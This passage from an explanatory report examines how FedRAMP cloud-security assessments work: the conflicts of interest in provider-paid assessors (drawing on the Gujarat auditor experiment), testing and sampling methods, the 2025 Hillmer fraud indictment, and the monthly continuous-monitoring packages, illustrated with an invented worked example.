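- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew about these "backchecks" but not where they would happen. The median backcheck took place ten days after the audit.
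- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy as measured by the backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

In the unchanged group, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 percent of audits. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 percent less likely to make such a false report.

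Some firms worked in both groups at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. When the researchers compared each firm's work across the two groups, they found that the same auditors reported more honestly under the new arrangement, so a better selection of firms does not explain the result.

Factories in the group with the new arrangement also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so these factories risked the heaviest penalties from an honest report.

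### How far the result carries over

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and the 29 percent figure does not carry over to FedRAMP. Gujarat's auditors often sold reports without doing the work, and the regulator barely read what they sent. A FedRAMP assessor submits test records and scan files with its report, and an agency official must sign a decision based on them. FedRAMP also reviews the package, though more narrowly than before. A large auditing firm has a reputation to protect with other clients, which may make blatant forgery unlikely.

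A FedRAMP assessment is also harder to check than a chimney measurement. A second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the two numbers, but much of a FedRAMP assessment consists of judgments on which honest assessors can disagree, such as whether a provider's procedure for removing former employees' access is good enough. Two providers interviewed for *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, complained that assessors interpreted the requirements inconsistently. Bias is no less likely in these judgments, but it is harder to prove because an outsider would struggle to tell leniency from ordinary disagreement.

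Professional rules did not protect Gujarat from the effects of payment, and that lesson does carry over. Like FedRAMP, Gujarat had qualifications, recertification every two years and the threat of expulsion. It also had a limit of three consecutive years, whereas FedRAMP's recognition rules set no limit on how long a provider may keep the same assessor.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories can still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even with backchecks. An assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements. If FedRAMP adopted only random assignment, it would therefore be unwise to expect the same improvement.

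The most obvious gap is that FedRAMP's recognition rules do not provide for backchecks, in which a second team repeats a sample of an assessor's tests on the provider's system. Instead, A2LA has long collected feedback forms from the assessor and the provider after an assessment. Providers are likely to complain about assessors who were slow or unreasonable but have no reason to report those who were too lenient.

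A limited version seems practical even without changing who pays. A second firm could rescan a random selection of servers, or ask for the records of 20 departed employees and check that their accounts were closed. The recheck would have to happen soon after the assessment, since cloud services change constantly, and it could not settle every disagreement of judgment. But an assessor that knew its work might be rechecked would have more reason to test carefully. The evidence from FedRAMP itself consists of individual cases, including the work of Coalfire and Kratos for Microsoft, which are discussed later.

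### The case for provider payment

The government would struggle to pay for the assessments itself. One provider told GAO that it had paid its assessor about $367,000. At that price, FedRAMP's entire allocation for fiscal 2026 would cover 27 assessments, a small fraction of the services it has certified. Agencies may not be able to pay either, since officials at five of the six that GAO questioned said they lacked the money, staff or time to sponsor a service. It is also reasonable for providers to pay, since they expect to profit from entering the market.

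Providers have some reason to want a competent assessor. A poor report can force them to resubmit the package, and an assessor in remediation can delay them for months. A company that runs an unusual system also benefits from choosing a firm that understands it. If assessors were assigned purely at random, a firm that normally examines small payroll applications could be assigned to assess AWS.

These are good arguments for having providers pay, but they do not show that providers should also choose their assessors. FedRAMP could charge each provider a fee, put the money in a common fund and assign an assessor from those qualified for the type of service. Gujarat already separated its factories into classes and reserved audits of the most polluting for engineering colleges, so assignment can take expertise into account. The difficulty is that someone would have to set fair fees for services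 as different as a scheduling app and Azure, manage hundreds of assignments a year and deal with providers that object to their assessor. FedRAMP's small office could hardly do this without more staff.

Providers shop around for assessors. One told GAO that it was difficult to find an assessor who fitted its "priorities and budget". A company might say this because it wants a fair price and a convenient date, which is proper, or because it wants an assessor who asks fewer questions.

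### What an assessment costs

GAO asked 13 providers what they had spent to obtain FedRAMP authorizations between 2020 and 2022. Eight gave estimates, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. The range is misleading because the providers counted different things. All eight included the assessor's fee, but four left out their own labor and contractors, while three included the cost of upgrading their systems. The $367,000 mentioned above was for the assessor alone. A small business that reported $3 million had counted the assessor's fee and its own labor, contractors and new infrastructure. The sample was also too small to represent providers in general.

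The FedRAMP Authorization Act requires FedRAMP to review the costs of independent assessment regularly, but *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs*, FedRAMP's proposal of 13 January 2026, admitted that the program had "no insight into these costs". FedRAMP proposed that every provider report the price, hours of work and dates of each assessment. Rev5 providers would also have reported past costs going back to their first authorization, with a signed statement from the assessor confirming the current figures. FedRAMP would have kept the companies' names confidential. It would have denied certification to any provider that refused to report the cost of its initial assessment, and barred that provider from resubmitting for three months. An already certified provider that refused to report could have lost its certification for at least six months.

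Thirty commenters sent 48 comments. Many objected that the price was a private matter between two companies and had no bearing on security. Others pointed out that services differ too much for price comparisons to mean anything, and some warned that companies might falsify their figures. On 18 February 2026, FedRAMP agreed in *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026) that the requirement was unreasonable and abandoned it. It would rely on the limited information already public, and it promised a new round of comment before any second attempt. A week later it also dropped a plan to publish prices on the Marketplace. Nearly all the agencies that commented had welcomed that plan, and nearly all the companies had opposed it.

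FedRAMP had asked for hours as well as prices, and it could have compared services of similar size and Class. The objection about comparing prices is right for very different services, such as Azure and a scheduling app, where a difference in price would not indicate the quality of either assessment. In Gujarat, a price below the cost of the work was an early sign that auditors were not doing it. If an assessor spends 200 hours on a service when its competitors spend 1,000 on similar ones, an agency would want to know why. Without the reporting rule, the agency itself would have to get the hours from the provider or the assessor.

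## Testing a cloud service, step by step

An assessor spends those hours comparing the provider's written description of its service with the service itself. As of December 2026, FedRAMP has two procedures for this. Under the older Rev5 procedure, the assessor writes a formal plan before testing and a formal report afterwards. Under the 2026 rules, FedRAMP no longer requires either document and expects the assessor to examine the running system more closely.

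The 2026 procedure has applied to new 20x certifications since 4 July 2026. For Rev5, FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) sets the same timetable as for the new baselines, which begins on 1 January 2027. A Rev5 provider that starts its yearly assessment in December 2026 can therefore still use the older procedure, and may not have to switch until the next one a year later.

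### Planning the assessment

Under the older procedure, the provider first writes a system security plan explaining how the service meets each control. The assessor then writes a security assessment plan listing the controls it will test, its methods and its schedule. The provider and the assessor agree on this plan. For a yearly assessment, they also brief the agencies that use the service. FedRAMP's *Annual Assessments* advises them to make the plan available because some agencies will want to read it.

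The assessor needs the provider's cooperation. The provider has to give the assessor accounts to log in with, and it has to be able to tell the assessor's test attacks from real ones. But the provider also learns in advance what the assessor will examine, so it can prepare those parts first.

Some providers commission a readiness assessment before the full one. The assessor checks whether the main technical capabilities work in the live service and attests that the provider is ready for the full assessment. FedRAMP does not accept conditional attestations.

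### Examine, interview, test

FedRAMP bases its testing on SP 800-53A, NIST's guide to assessing the controls in the SP 800-53 catalog. The guide breaks each control into short statements, and the assessor decides whether the provider satisfies each one. The assessor can examine existing evidence, such as a policy, a log or a configuration setting, interview the people who do the work, or test a system or procedure by running it and comparing the result with the expected one.

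Suppose our case-management company claims that it disables the accounts of departing employees within a day. The assessor examines the written procedure and compares the personnel department's list of departures with the list of active accounts. It interviews the administrator who disables accounts and asks how she learns that someone has left. She may say that the personnel department emails her about employees but not about contractors. Finally, the assessor watches her disable an account and then tries to log in with it.

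The assessor needs more than one method because each can miss a fault that another finds. A document may describe a procedure that nobody follows, and an administrator may describe a task without knowing that the software has stopped performing it. The login attempt is the most direct evidence, but it covers only one account on one day, when everyone knew the assessor was watching.

### Scanning for known flaws

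A vulnerability scanner is a program that checks machines for known flaws. If it works only from the network, it detects roughly what an outsider could, namely which ports are open and which software responds. In an authenticated scan, the scanner also logs in to each machine and reads its settings and the versions of its installed software. It can then find an outdated program that doesn't respond over the network but would help an intruder who had already got in.

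An authenticated scan can fail without an obvious error. If the password is wrong, the scanner may test only what is visible from outside and produce a misleadingly short list of flaws. The assessor therefore has to check that the logins worked. Under the older procedure, it submits the scan files with its report, so an agency with enough staff and time can check too. Providers also run their own scans between assessments.

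### The penetration test

A scanner finds known flaws one at a time, and a penetration tester tries to use them to break in. The guidance in FedRAMP (2022), which still governs the older procedure, requires testers to try six attack paths.

| Where the attack starts | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Outside, against the provider's staff | Sends phishing emails to administrators and others with access to the service |
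| The internet | Attacks the service's public addresses, with protective filters bypassed |
| A customer's account | Uses the most powerful kind of customer account to try to reach the provider's management systems |
| One customer's account, against another's | Uses one of two full customer accounts to try to break into the other |
| The mobile app | Tries to reach the service or its management systems through the app, if there is one |
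| Software on the customer's own machines | Tests any components that customers must install to use the service |

Several of the rules make the attack easier than a real one. The provider must let the phishing emails through its spam filter because the purpose is to test the staff. Anyone who types anything into the fake login page fails, even if the password is made up. The assessor reports the number of failures and the roles of the people involved, but not their names, and destroys any passwords it captures.

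The test must take place on the production system, which customers use, because a provider's test copy is rarely identical to it. A provider may reasonably fear that the test will interrupt the service, and it can ask the authorizing official for permission to leave an attack path out of the test. But the assessor may record the missing test as a high-risk finding, which gives the provider a good reason to allow the test.

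The tester must also describe how weaknesses combine. Suppose a help page reveals the pattern of staff usernames, and the login page allows unlimited password guesses. A scanner might rate each weakness as minor, but together they could let a stranger into a support account that can open any agency's files.

The 2022 guidance dropped a path in which the tester started inside the provider's corporate network. The assessment firm Coalfire welcomed the change because such tests had always been hard to coordinate. The loss matters because an intruder who has fooled one employee often starts inside that network. In a draft, FedRAMP (2024) added requirements for red-team exercises, broader simulated attacks that also test whether the defenders notice. The 2026 rules put these exercises on the yearly list of controls for Classes C and D.

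Under the older procedure, the initial penetration test must happen no more than six months before the assessor submits its report, and later tests must happen at least every 12 months. The 2026 assessment rules keep penetration testing on the yearly list but do not repeat the six paths. The last two paths are also hard to reconcile with the new rules, because FedRAMP's scope now excludes software on customers' machines if the provider does not fully manage that software.

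### From findings to a decision

The assessor records each weakness in a findings table, officially called the Risk Exposure Table. For a weakness found in the penetration test, the assessor describes the problem and its effect, rates the risk, recommends a fix and attaches evidence.

The provider can repair some weaknesses before the assessor finishes. FedRAMP advises both sides to leave time for a draft report, repairs and retesting. The final security assessment report lists the weaknesses that the provider corrected during testing as well as those that remain. The corrected weaknesses are useful to an agency because a provider that repaired 60 serious weaknesses in the last fortnight may have none left but still maintain its security poorly. The provider lists the remaining weaknesses in its plan of action with repair dates.

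The report also includes a workbook of individual test results, the penetration-test report, the scan files and other evidence. The assessor must recommend for or against authorization and cannot attach conditions. For example, if the backups do not work, it cannot recommend authorization on the promise that they will be fixed later.

The agency's authorizing official reads all this and can ask for more testing, for example if the penetration tester skipped a common form of attack. After the official accepts the risk, FedRAMP reviews the package and can ask the assessor for more evidence. Incomplete or inaccurate testing can invalidate the package, which delays the agency.

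### What changes under the 2026 rules

FedRAMP now divides the assessor's work into verification (checking whether the provider has put in place the measures it documented) and validation (checking whether those measures work). The assessor must do both for each "practice", FedRAMP's collective term for requirements such as Rev5 controls and Key Security Indicators.

For both questions, the assessor must inspect the measures at a technical level, including the underlying code where appropriate, and may not rely only on documents or screenshots. Screenshots alone are weak evidence because the provider chooses which screen, machine and moment they show. Under FedRAMP's guidance, assessors should also observe live processes, question the provider's engineers and independently test their explanations.

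FedRAMP also expects assessors to check every applicable FedRAMP rule at every assessment, on top of the controls. This adds hundreds of items, although FedRAMP expects most to be quick to check. FedRAMP forbids "ghost rules", unwritten requirements that assessors enforce anyway. That should help with the inconsistent interpretations that providers described to GAO.

The assessor gives the provider a short account of how it tested each practice and what it found, and the provider places this in its Security Decision Record. The assessor also writes an overall summary, including failures and disputes, for the overview that opens the certification package. It no longer delivers its own report. When FedRAMP certifies a service directly, the assessor makes no overall recommendation, but FedRAMP expects it to take part in the review and explain its findings.

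An agency benefits from seeing the provider's claim and the assessor's result side by side, but the provider now keeps the document that contains the assessor's criticism. The provider may change the layout of the assessor's findings but not their meaning, and the assessor must check this. The assessment rules do not require the assessor to publish or sign a separate copy, so if the provider altered a sentence after that check, an agency would have nothing to compare it with unless it asked the assessor.

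Agencies that sponsor a service through the older route can still ask for the traditional plan, report and screenshots. The provider and assessor must then satisfy both the agency and FedRAMP's new rules, so some will prepare two sets of documents during the transition.

The new rules also let assessors give general advice during an assessment, as long as it does not compromise their objectivity. For example, an assessor may suggest a clearer way to present evidence but may not tell the provider that a particular design will pass. This limit will be hard to enforce, because an engineer who hears "most of our clients do it this way" will infer that the design is likely to pass.

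### A physical control from claim to finding

PE-03, physical access control, requires the provider to check that people are authorized before they enter, to log entries, to escort visitors where necessary, and to keep track of keys and similar devices. Suppose an infrastructure provider claims that only people on an approved list can enter its server hall, that each person needs a badge and a PIN, and that the door system records every entry.

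The assessor examines the approved list, the written procedure and three months of entry records. It then interviews a guard and asks what happens when an employee forgets his badge. The guard says he checks the person's identity and signs him in on paper. The claim did not mention a paper log, so the assessor asks to see it and finds that one month is missing.

The assessor selects 25 people who have left, using personnel and contractor records rather than the badge system, which would still list former workers as current if nobody had cancelled their badges. The assessor finds that two former contractors' badges still open the loading dock.

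The assessor records that departed contractors keep physical access and attaches the badge records. The provider cancels both badges and arranges for the contracting firm to report departures on the day they happen. The assessor tries the badges again, and they no longer open the door. The assessor can now mark this weakness as corrected, although it will want to see the new arrangement work for an actual departure. The finding about the missing month of paper records stays open because the provider cannot recreate them.

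Under the 2026 rules, the assessor would verify the claim by reading the door system's current settings, and validate it by presenting a cancelled badge at the door. The assessor could read the settings from anywhere, but would need somebody in the building to test the badge.

### A technical control from claim to finding

FedRAMP illustrates the difference between verification and validation with a firewall, which blocks unwanted network traffic. Suppose our case-management company claims that its case database accepts connections only from its application servers. The relevant control, SC-07 (05), requires a system to refuse all network traffic by default and allow only exceptions.

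In a traditional assessment, the company might supply a screenshot of the firewall rule, and the assessor might confirm it with the network engineer and then try a connection. For verification under the 2026 rules, the company would preferably show how it deploys the rule from the master copy of its configuration. The assessor can then see whether every database gets the same rule or whether an engineer set one by hand. In this example, the master copy is correct.

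For validation, the company supplies figures on the traffic that its firewall blocks and allows. The assessor also tries to connect to each database from an unapproved machine. The main database refuses the connection, but a duplicate that an engineer created during last month's upgrade accepts it. She had opened the firewall for the upgrade and forgotten to close it. Verification would have missed the open firewall if the assessor had checked only the master copy.

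The assessor reports the failure under SC-07 (05). The company deploys the correct rule to the copy, and the assessor tries again and cannot connect. Because the control had a negative finding, the 2026 rules still require the company to include it in the next independent assessment. This is sensible, since the next upgrade may bring another forgotten exception.

### The yearly and three-year cycle

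Both procedures require an independent assessment every year. For Classes B to D, a 20x provider must include all applicable Key Security Indicators each time. A Class A provider follows the schedule of the outside security framework that its certification is based on.

A Rev5 provider must have a core list of controls tested every year and every applicable control tested at least once every three years. Under the 2026 rules, the core list has about 30 controls for Class B, 80 for Class C and 100 for Class D. Class C has 322 controls, so if a provider spreads the other 242 evenly over three years, the assessor tests about 160 a year, or half the total. FedRAMP recommends testing every control every year but does not require it.

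The core list seems to have shrunk. Schellman counted 129 core controls in the older yearly assessment, and the assessor chose about a third of the rest to add each year. The provider had to supply new evidence for the core controls each year.

The older procedure also requires the assessor to check several things that a simple rotation could miss:

- controls affected by changes to the service since the last assessment
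- weaknesses that the provider claims to have repaired, and those it says it cannot repair until a supplier acts
- controls that the provider has marked as not applicable

The last item guards against providers avoiding controls by wrongly marking them as not applicable. If a provider marks the wireless-network controls as not applicable, for example, the assessor has to confirm that there is no wireless network.

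The minimum testing required for buildings is low. PE-03 is the only physical-protection control on the core list at every Class from B to D. A Class C provider has 18 other physical-protection controls, including those on visitor records and emergency power, but its assessor needs to examine each only once every three years.

### Sampling machines and buildings

A large provider may have tens of thousands of servers and dozens of data centers, too many for an assessor to inspect by hand. SP 800-53A describes three levels of coverage. At the lowest level, the assessor takes a representative sample. The middle level adds particularly important items, such as the server that controls all the others. The highest level also requires a larger sample.

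Under the older procedure, the provider and assessor settle the scope of testing in the assessment plan. The rules of engagement must describe how one kind of sample, the staff who receive phishing emails, is selected, and the authorizing official must approve the selection. The 2026 rules let the provider use representative samples where appropriate, but require it to document and explain them. FedRAMP does not require the assessor to draw the sample, or require that it be random. An assessor can reject a poor sample, but the provider may well make the first selection.

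Random selection lets the assessor calculate how likely a sample is to miss a flaw, which isn't possible if the provider picks the servers. Suppose a provider has 10,000 servers and 1 percent of them have a serious flaw. A random sample of 300 will include at least one flawed server about 95 percent of the time. But if only one server is flawed, perhaps the forgotten database described earlier, a sample of that size has a 3 percent chance of including it.

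A program can check the settings of all 10,000 servers overnight, so FedRAMP expects highly automated services to need little sampling. However, the program can only check the servers on its list.

Buildings are harder to check by sampling. Suppose a provider has 40 data centers, four of which have a faulty side door, and the assessor visits four at random. The assessor has a 64 percent chance of missing all the faulty ones, and would need ten years to see all 40 at four new sites a year. The three-year rule does not help because it applies to controls, so an assessor can examine PE-03 every year without ever entering a particular building.

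FedRAMP's assessment rules do not set a minimum number of sites or require an in-person visit. The penetration test does not make up for this, because none of its six mandatory attack paths begins with an attempt to enter a data center. FedRAMP's 2022 guidance does list unauthorized physical access among the threats to consider, and the test plan must account for physical break-ins. Smaller tenants' assessors do not make up for it either, since they can rely on the infrastructure provider's certification.

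A few visits can be enough if all the sites work the same way. If one central system controls the badges at all 40 sites, the assessor can check every badge from an office and travel only to confirm that the doors match the records. But providers also lease space in other companies' buildings, where the landlord may run the front desk. A sample of four new, company-owned sites would not cover a landlord's paper visitor book. A sensible assessor would group the sites by owner, age and security system, choose at random within each group, and announce the choice as late as possible.

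### Missing access and outdated documents

Assessors also miss weaknesses in parts of the service they are not allowed to test. The 2022 guidance forbids penetration testers to attack anything without explicit permission, and the provider must obtain permission from its suppliers. This is a proper legal safeguard, but if a supplier refuses, the assessor cannot test that part. The assessor should then report the gap so that the agency does not assume the untested part passed.

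The government's own reviewers can face the same problem. ProPublica's *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit." They Approved It Anyway* reported that FedRAMP's staff lacked confidence in their assessment of one Microsoft service because documentation was missing, a case discussed later.

Outdated documents are a more ordinary cause. Under the older procedure, a provider must review its system security plan at least once a year, while its engineers may change the service every day. Suppose our case-management company replaces its login system in March but doesn't update the plan until December. An assessor who prepares from the plan in November will ask about the old system, interview the person who used to run it, and perhaps test a server that no longer handles logins. This can happen even if everyone answers honestly. The 2026 emphasis on live inspection should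 catch the problem sooner, because the assessor would look for the old login system and find that nobody uses it.

### Concealment and the 2025 indictment

None of these precautions is designed for a provider that tries to deceive. On 9 December 2025 a federal grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at a government contractor, over claims about the security of its cloud platform. SecurityWeek's *Former Accenture Employee Charged Over Cybersecurity Fraud* identifies the contractor as Accenture, although the court calls it only "Company A". Hillmer is the only defendant.

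The most detailed public account is a pretrial opinion by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *United States of America v. Danielle Hillmer*. The contractor in the case won a five-year Army contract in 2018 for a payroll, pension and benefits system. The contract required a Defense Department authorization. Prosecutors allege that Hillmer made false statements from about March 2020 to November 2021 to obtain that authorization, and to obtain and keep a FedRAMP High authorization.

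Prosecutors allege that a colleague repeatedly warned Hillmer that the platform did not comply. An outside firm, Kratos, allegedly told her that the company had not properly implemented more than 100 security controls and readiness requirements. Yet the system security plans described measures such as multi-factor login, automated account management and continuous monitoring as "fully implemented". In presentations to assessors and Army officials in 2021, she allegedly used old diagrams showing technologies the platform no longer had.

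The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in a press release, *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025), that Hillmer also told others to hide the true state of the system during tests and demonstrations. It says the documents containing false statements included assessment reports. If that is right, the independent check did not stop the deception, and false statements appeared under an assessor's name.

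Hillmer faces two counts of wire fraud, one of major government fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit. The maximum sentence is 20 years for wire fraud, ten for major fraud and five for each count of obstruction. She asked the court to order prosecutors to list the alleged false statements in more detail. After a hearing on 29 April 2026, the court refused, finding that she already had enough information to prepare her defense. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true, and she is presumed innocent unless convicted.

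If the allegations are true, some of the gaps would have been fairly easy to find on the live system. To check multi-factor login, an assessor could list every account and count those without a registered security key. To check central logging, it could trigger a harmless event on a machine it chose and look for the event in the central log a few minutes later. These tests are much harder to stage than a slide presentation, especially if the assessor does not say in advance which machine it will use.

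A manager who controls the assessor's access could also undermine a live inspection by connecting the assessor to a specially prepared copy of the system, or by leaving the worst machines off the inventory. The assessor would then need information from people the manager does not control, for example by talking privately with the colleague who had been giving warnings.

An assessor could also ask for earlier outside reviews. The 2026 rules require a provider to retest controls that failed its last FedRAMP assessment, but they do not require this for faults found by a consultant the provider hired for advice. In the Hillmer case, prosecutors had the outside firm's report, more than 30 witness interview reports, and internal spreadsheets tracking which controls the company had implemented. An assessor cannot force anyone to hand over such records, but it can ask for them and report a refusal.

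## The monthly package of scans, weaknesses and inventory

Between yearly assessments, agencies mostly rely on what the provider reports about itself. Under the older Rev5 procedure, the provider uploads a monthly package containing its updated plan of action, updated inventory and latest vulnerability scan reports.

The *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* (FedRAMP, 2025) gives the fullest description of this routine. It merged ten earlier guides when it appeared in November 2025, but was soon out of date. Since 24 June 2026, FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Overview*, a web version of the same text, has carried a warning that it is for reference only. Most Rev5 providers were still using the monthly routine that month. Providers could switch to the new vulnerability rules from 4 July 2026 and must follow them from 7 December. According to FedRAMP (2026), a provider that has not switched by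 then can keep its certification until 7 March 2027, but only under a corrective action plan and with notice to all agencies.

### What the provider scans

The older procedure requires the provider to scan its operating systems, web applications and databases at least once a month. Many services also run programs in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. The provider scans each container's template, called an image, before using it, and may run only containers whose image it has scanned in the past 30 days.

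For Moderate and High services, the scanner must log in to each machine wherever possible. Its account also needs enough privileges, because a scanner can log in and still miss flaws in files it cannot open. Where possible, the scan files record whether the login worked on each machine and how much access the scanner had. In its optional checklist for the older process, FedRAMP asks whether fewer than 10 percent of logins failed.

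A provider could also get a better result by weakening the scanner. To prevent this, the playbook requires the provider to turn on every test that does no damage and to update the scanner's list of known flaws for each monthly package. The provider must supply evidence that the scanner's settings still match those the assessor checked. The agency's authorizing official must approve any change beyond normal updates.

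Large providers can scan a sample of their machines. If a provider builds 1,000 servers from the same image and manages them as a group, it may scan some of them and treat the result as true of all. It must be able to show that the servers are identical, and it must choose a new random sample every month. The assessor has to attest that the sample is large enough, and the authorizing official has to approve the method. FedRAMP still recommends scanning every machine that outsiders can reach.

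These conditions are stricter than the 2026 assessment rules, which do not require random samples. They also require the provider to discuss with the official any difference in findings between supposedly identical servers. The provider may have to open a high-risk entry in its plan of action, and the official can then withdraw permission to sample.

### How a finding enters the plan of action

The scanner reports each flaw separately for each machine. If 150 servers run the same outdated program, the scan file contains 150 findings, but the provider has only one weakness to repair, so it makes one entry in the plan of action and lists the affected servers there. The provider may split the entry if different machines need different repairs, but it may not combine separate weaknesses into one.

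The severity of a known flaw normally comes from a public scoring system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. If NIST's national database has a base score for the flaw, the provider must use it as the original rating. The base score describes the flaw in general, so it is the same whether the affected server faces the internet or sits behind three firewalls.

In its guide to the plan's template, FedRAMP (2021) gives providers 30 days from detection to repair weaknesses of high or critical severity, 90 days for moderate ones and 180 days for low ones. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and the catalog's deadlines, some of which are shorter, take precedence.

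Each entry names the affected control, the machines, the person responsible and the planned repair. The provider may not change the date it first detected the weakness. It may move the original repair deadline only if an official approves a lower severity or a supplier releases a repair the provider was waiting for. If it falls behind, it records the new plan in a separate column. An agency can therefore see how old a weakness is even after the provider has revised its plan several times.

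FedRAMP's documents are less clear about when a scanner finding must go into the plan. The 2021 guide lets the provider leave it out until the repair is late, as long as the authorizing official receives the raw scan files. Weaknesses found in other ways, such as interviews or penetration tests, go in immediately. The playbook requires a separate entry for each unique weakness and doesn't mention the exception for findings that are not yet late. It requires the provider to upload raw scan files only if its agreements with agencies call for them. If an agency has no such agreement and its provider still follows the 2021 guide, the agency may see scanner findings only once they are overdue.

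In March 2026, FedRAMP proposed that providers share their monthly scans and plans with all their agency customers and with FedRAMP, unless they adopted the new vulnerability rules. The proposal would also have required assessors to report gaps in this monitoring as high-impact findings (Smith, 2026, *FedRAMP Seeks Input on Updated Continuous Monitoring Requirements*). In June, FedRAMP instead moved up the replacement of the whole routine, previously planned for June 2027.

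To close an entry, the provider repairs the weakness and keeps evidence of the repair. The assessor checks that evidence at the next yearly assessment. An agency can ask to see it sooner. If none does, agencies have to rely on the provider's word for almost a year when a repair is made shortly after an assessment.

### Deviation requests and slow suppliers

Sometimes the provider thinks the normal deadline should not apply. It can then send the authorizing official one of three kinds of deviation request:

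- A **false positive** is a flaw that the scanner reported but that does not exist. For example, a supplier may have repaired a program without changing its version number. If the official agrees, the provider closes the entry.
- A **risk adjustment** lowers the severity of a real flaw because something about the service makes it less dangerous. If the official approves, the deadline moves to the one for the new severity. FedRAMP's checklist warns that a drop from high to low is unacceptable in most cases.
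- An **operational requirement** is a real flaw that the provider cannot repair without disrupting the service. The entry stays open, and the provider must reconsider it periodically. FedRAMP does not approve these for high-severity flaws.

The last restriction still lets a provider add safeguards, obtain a risk adjustment from high to moderate, and then ask to keep the flaw as an operational requirement. Each step may be reasonable, since some old software cannot be replaced quickly. But a flaw whose public score is high can then stay in the service indefinitely with the official's approval.

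If the provider has to wait for another company to release a repair, it must ask that supplier about progress at least every 30 days and record the date. As long as it does this, FedRAMP does not count the entry as late. Once the supplier releases the repair, the provider gets the usual 30, 90 or 180 days to install it. The optional checklist also asks for evidence that the supplier has announced concrete plans for a repair.

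Penalizing a provider for another company's delay would be unfair, but the provider can often do something besides wait, such as turn off the affected feature or change suppliers. Under the 2021 guide, a provider could wait two years for a repair, send about 24 inquiries and never have an overdue entry.

### One month at the case-management company

Suppose our case-management company has a Class C certification and is still following the older procedure in October 2026. Its package contains the following figures, all invented.

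| October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Servers in the inventory | 200 |
| Servers in the scan files | 196 |
| Servers in both | 193 |
| Scanned servers where the login failed | 24 |
| Raw findings | 1,480 |
| Unique weaknesses in the scan files | 62 |
| Open entries in the plan on 1 October | 58 |
| New entries | 14 |
| Closed entries | 12 |
| Open entries on 31 October | 60 |
| Overdue entries, all high severity | 5 |
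| Deviation requests | 1 |

Comparing server names shows that seven of the 200 servers in the inventory are missing from the scan, and that three of the 196 servers in the scan are not in the inventory. Comparing only the totals would suggest that the company missed four servers.

The seven may be temporary servers that the company shut down before the scan. The reviewer can check, because providers must tag short-lived machines as temporary. But if one is the main case database, and September's scan also missed it, the reviewer should ask whether someone is excluding it, perhaps because scanning slows it down. The three unlisted servers are more worrying, because someone started them without recording them. One could be a forgotten copy of the database, like the one described earlier. The reviewer should also ask whether they are part of a change that the agencies never approved.

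The scanner failed to log in to 24 of 196 servers, or 12 percent, which is above the checklist's limit. In September it failed on only five. Over the same period, raw findings fell by about a fifth, from 1,900 to 1,480. This drop may not mean that the company's security improved, because the scanner may have missed weaknesses on the servers it couldn't log in to.

The failed logins also cast doubt on some of the 12 closed entries. Suppose four of those entries concerned only servers on that list of 24. Their flaws would disappear from the scan whether or not the company repaired them, so the reviewer needs other evidence, such as a record of the installed update.

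All 60 open entries also appear in the scan files, which leaves two of the 62 weaknesses without an open entry. The company closed one of them in October, but the repair may have missed a few servers, or the company may have scanned before finishing the repair. The other affects only one server, which is among the three unlisted ones, so the company had no inventory record to attach it to. The difference between 1,480 findings and 62 weaknesses is normal. The average weakness appears on about 24 servers because companies often build many servers from the same image.

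The deviation request concerns one of the five overdue entries. The company detected this flaw 41 days ago and wants the severity lowered from high to moderate, because the affected server accepts connections from only two other machines. If the official agrees, the deadline moves from 30 days to 90, and the company has four overdue entries, one fewer than the number at which FedRAMP suggests that agencies start a formal review. The company may be right about the risk. But it was supposed to submit the request as soon as it thought an adjustment was appropriate, so the reviewer should ask why it waited until 11 days after the deadline.

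FedRAMP's checklist suggests several other comparisons between months. A reviewer can look for machines that appear or disappear without a change request, settings that have drifted from those the assessor saw, and network ports that are open in every scan even though they are in the range meant for temporary connections. Some findings need a second entry because they show that a control has failed. For example, a program that its supplier no longer supports has known flaws, and its use also means that the provider is not replacing old software as the controls require.

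Nearly every mismatch in the October package could have an innocent explanation. The reviewer cannot tell from the files alone which explanation is right, but can ask much better questions than someone who has seen only the company's summary.

### Who reads the package

Providers with Low and Moderate services upload the package to FedRAMP's repository on USDA Connect.gov, a government file-sharing site. Providers with High services keep it in their own repositories. At each agency, the authorizing official is responsible for reviewing the package but usually delegates the work to a security officer.

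FedRAMP says in the playbook that it lacks the capacity to actively monitor all Rev5 services, so if the agencies do not read the October package, probably nobody in the government does. FedRAMP does check whether the yearly assessment package is present and complete, whether the latest assessment report still recommends authorization, and whether the Marketplace shows the right status.

FedRAMP's version of the monitoring control, CA-07, requires a provider with more than one agency customer to hold a joint review. FedRAMP recommends a one-hour meeting every month, a week after the provider uploads the files. The provider first drafts a charter that lists the members, the schedule and how the group makes decisions, and the agencies comment on it. Assessors usually attend only when they have results to present.

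The one-hour meeting is too short to discuss 60 entries, so it focuses on overdue entries, entries waiting for suppliers, deviation requests, planned changes and recent incidents. The provider can skip the meeting if little has changed, but it still has to upload the files.

FedRAMP describes two ways for the group to decide on deviation requests and changes. The group can choose voting members, preferably two or more, who decide for everyone. Or it can allow a comment period, typically two weeks, after which a request counts as approved if nobody has objected.

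Both save a lot of work, because a provider with 40 agency customers would otherwise need 40 decisions on each request. The comment period is riskier because it treats silence as consent, whereas voting members know that the decision is theirs. Suppose our company presents its risk adjustment to representatives of 12 agencies at the November meeting. Each may assume that one of the larger agencies has examined the firewall rules. If they all do, the entry will no longer be overdue two weeks later, although nobody will have checked whether the server accepts connections from only two machines.

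### From a finding review to revocation

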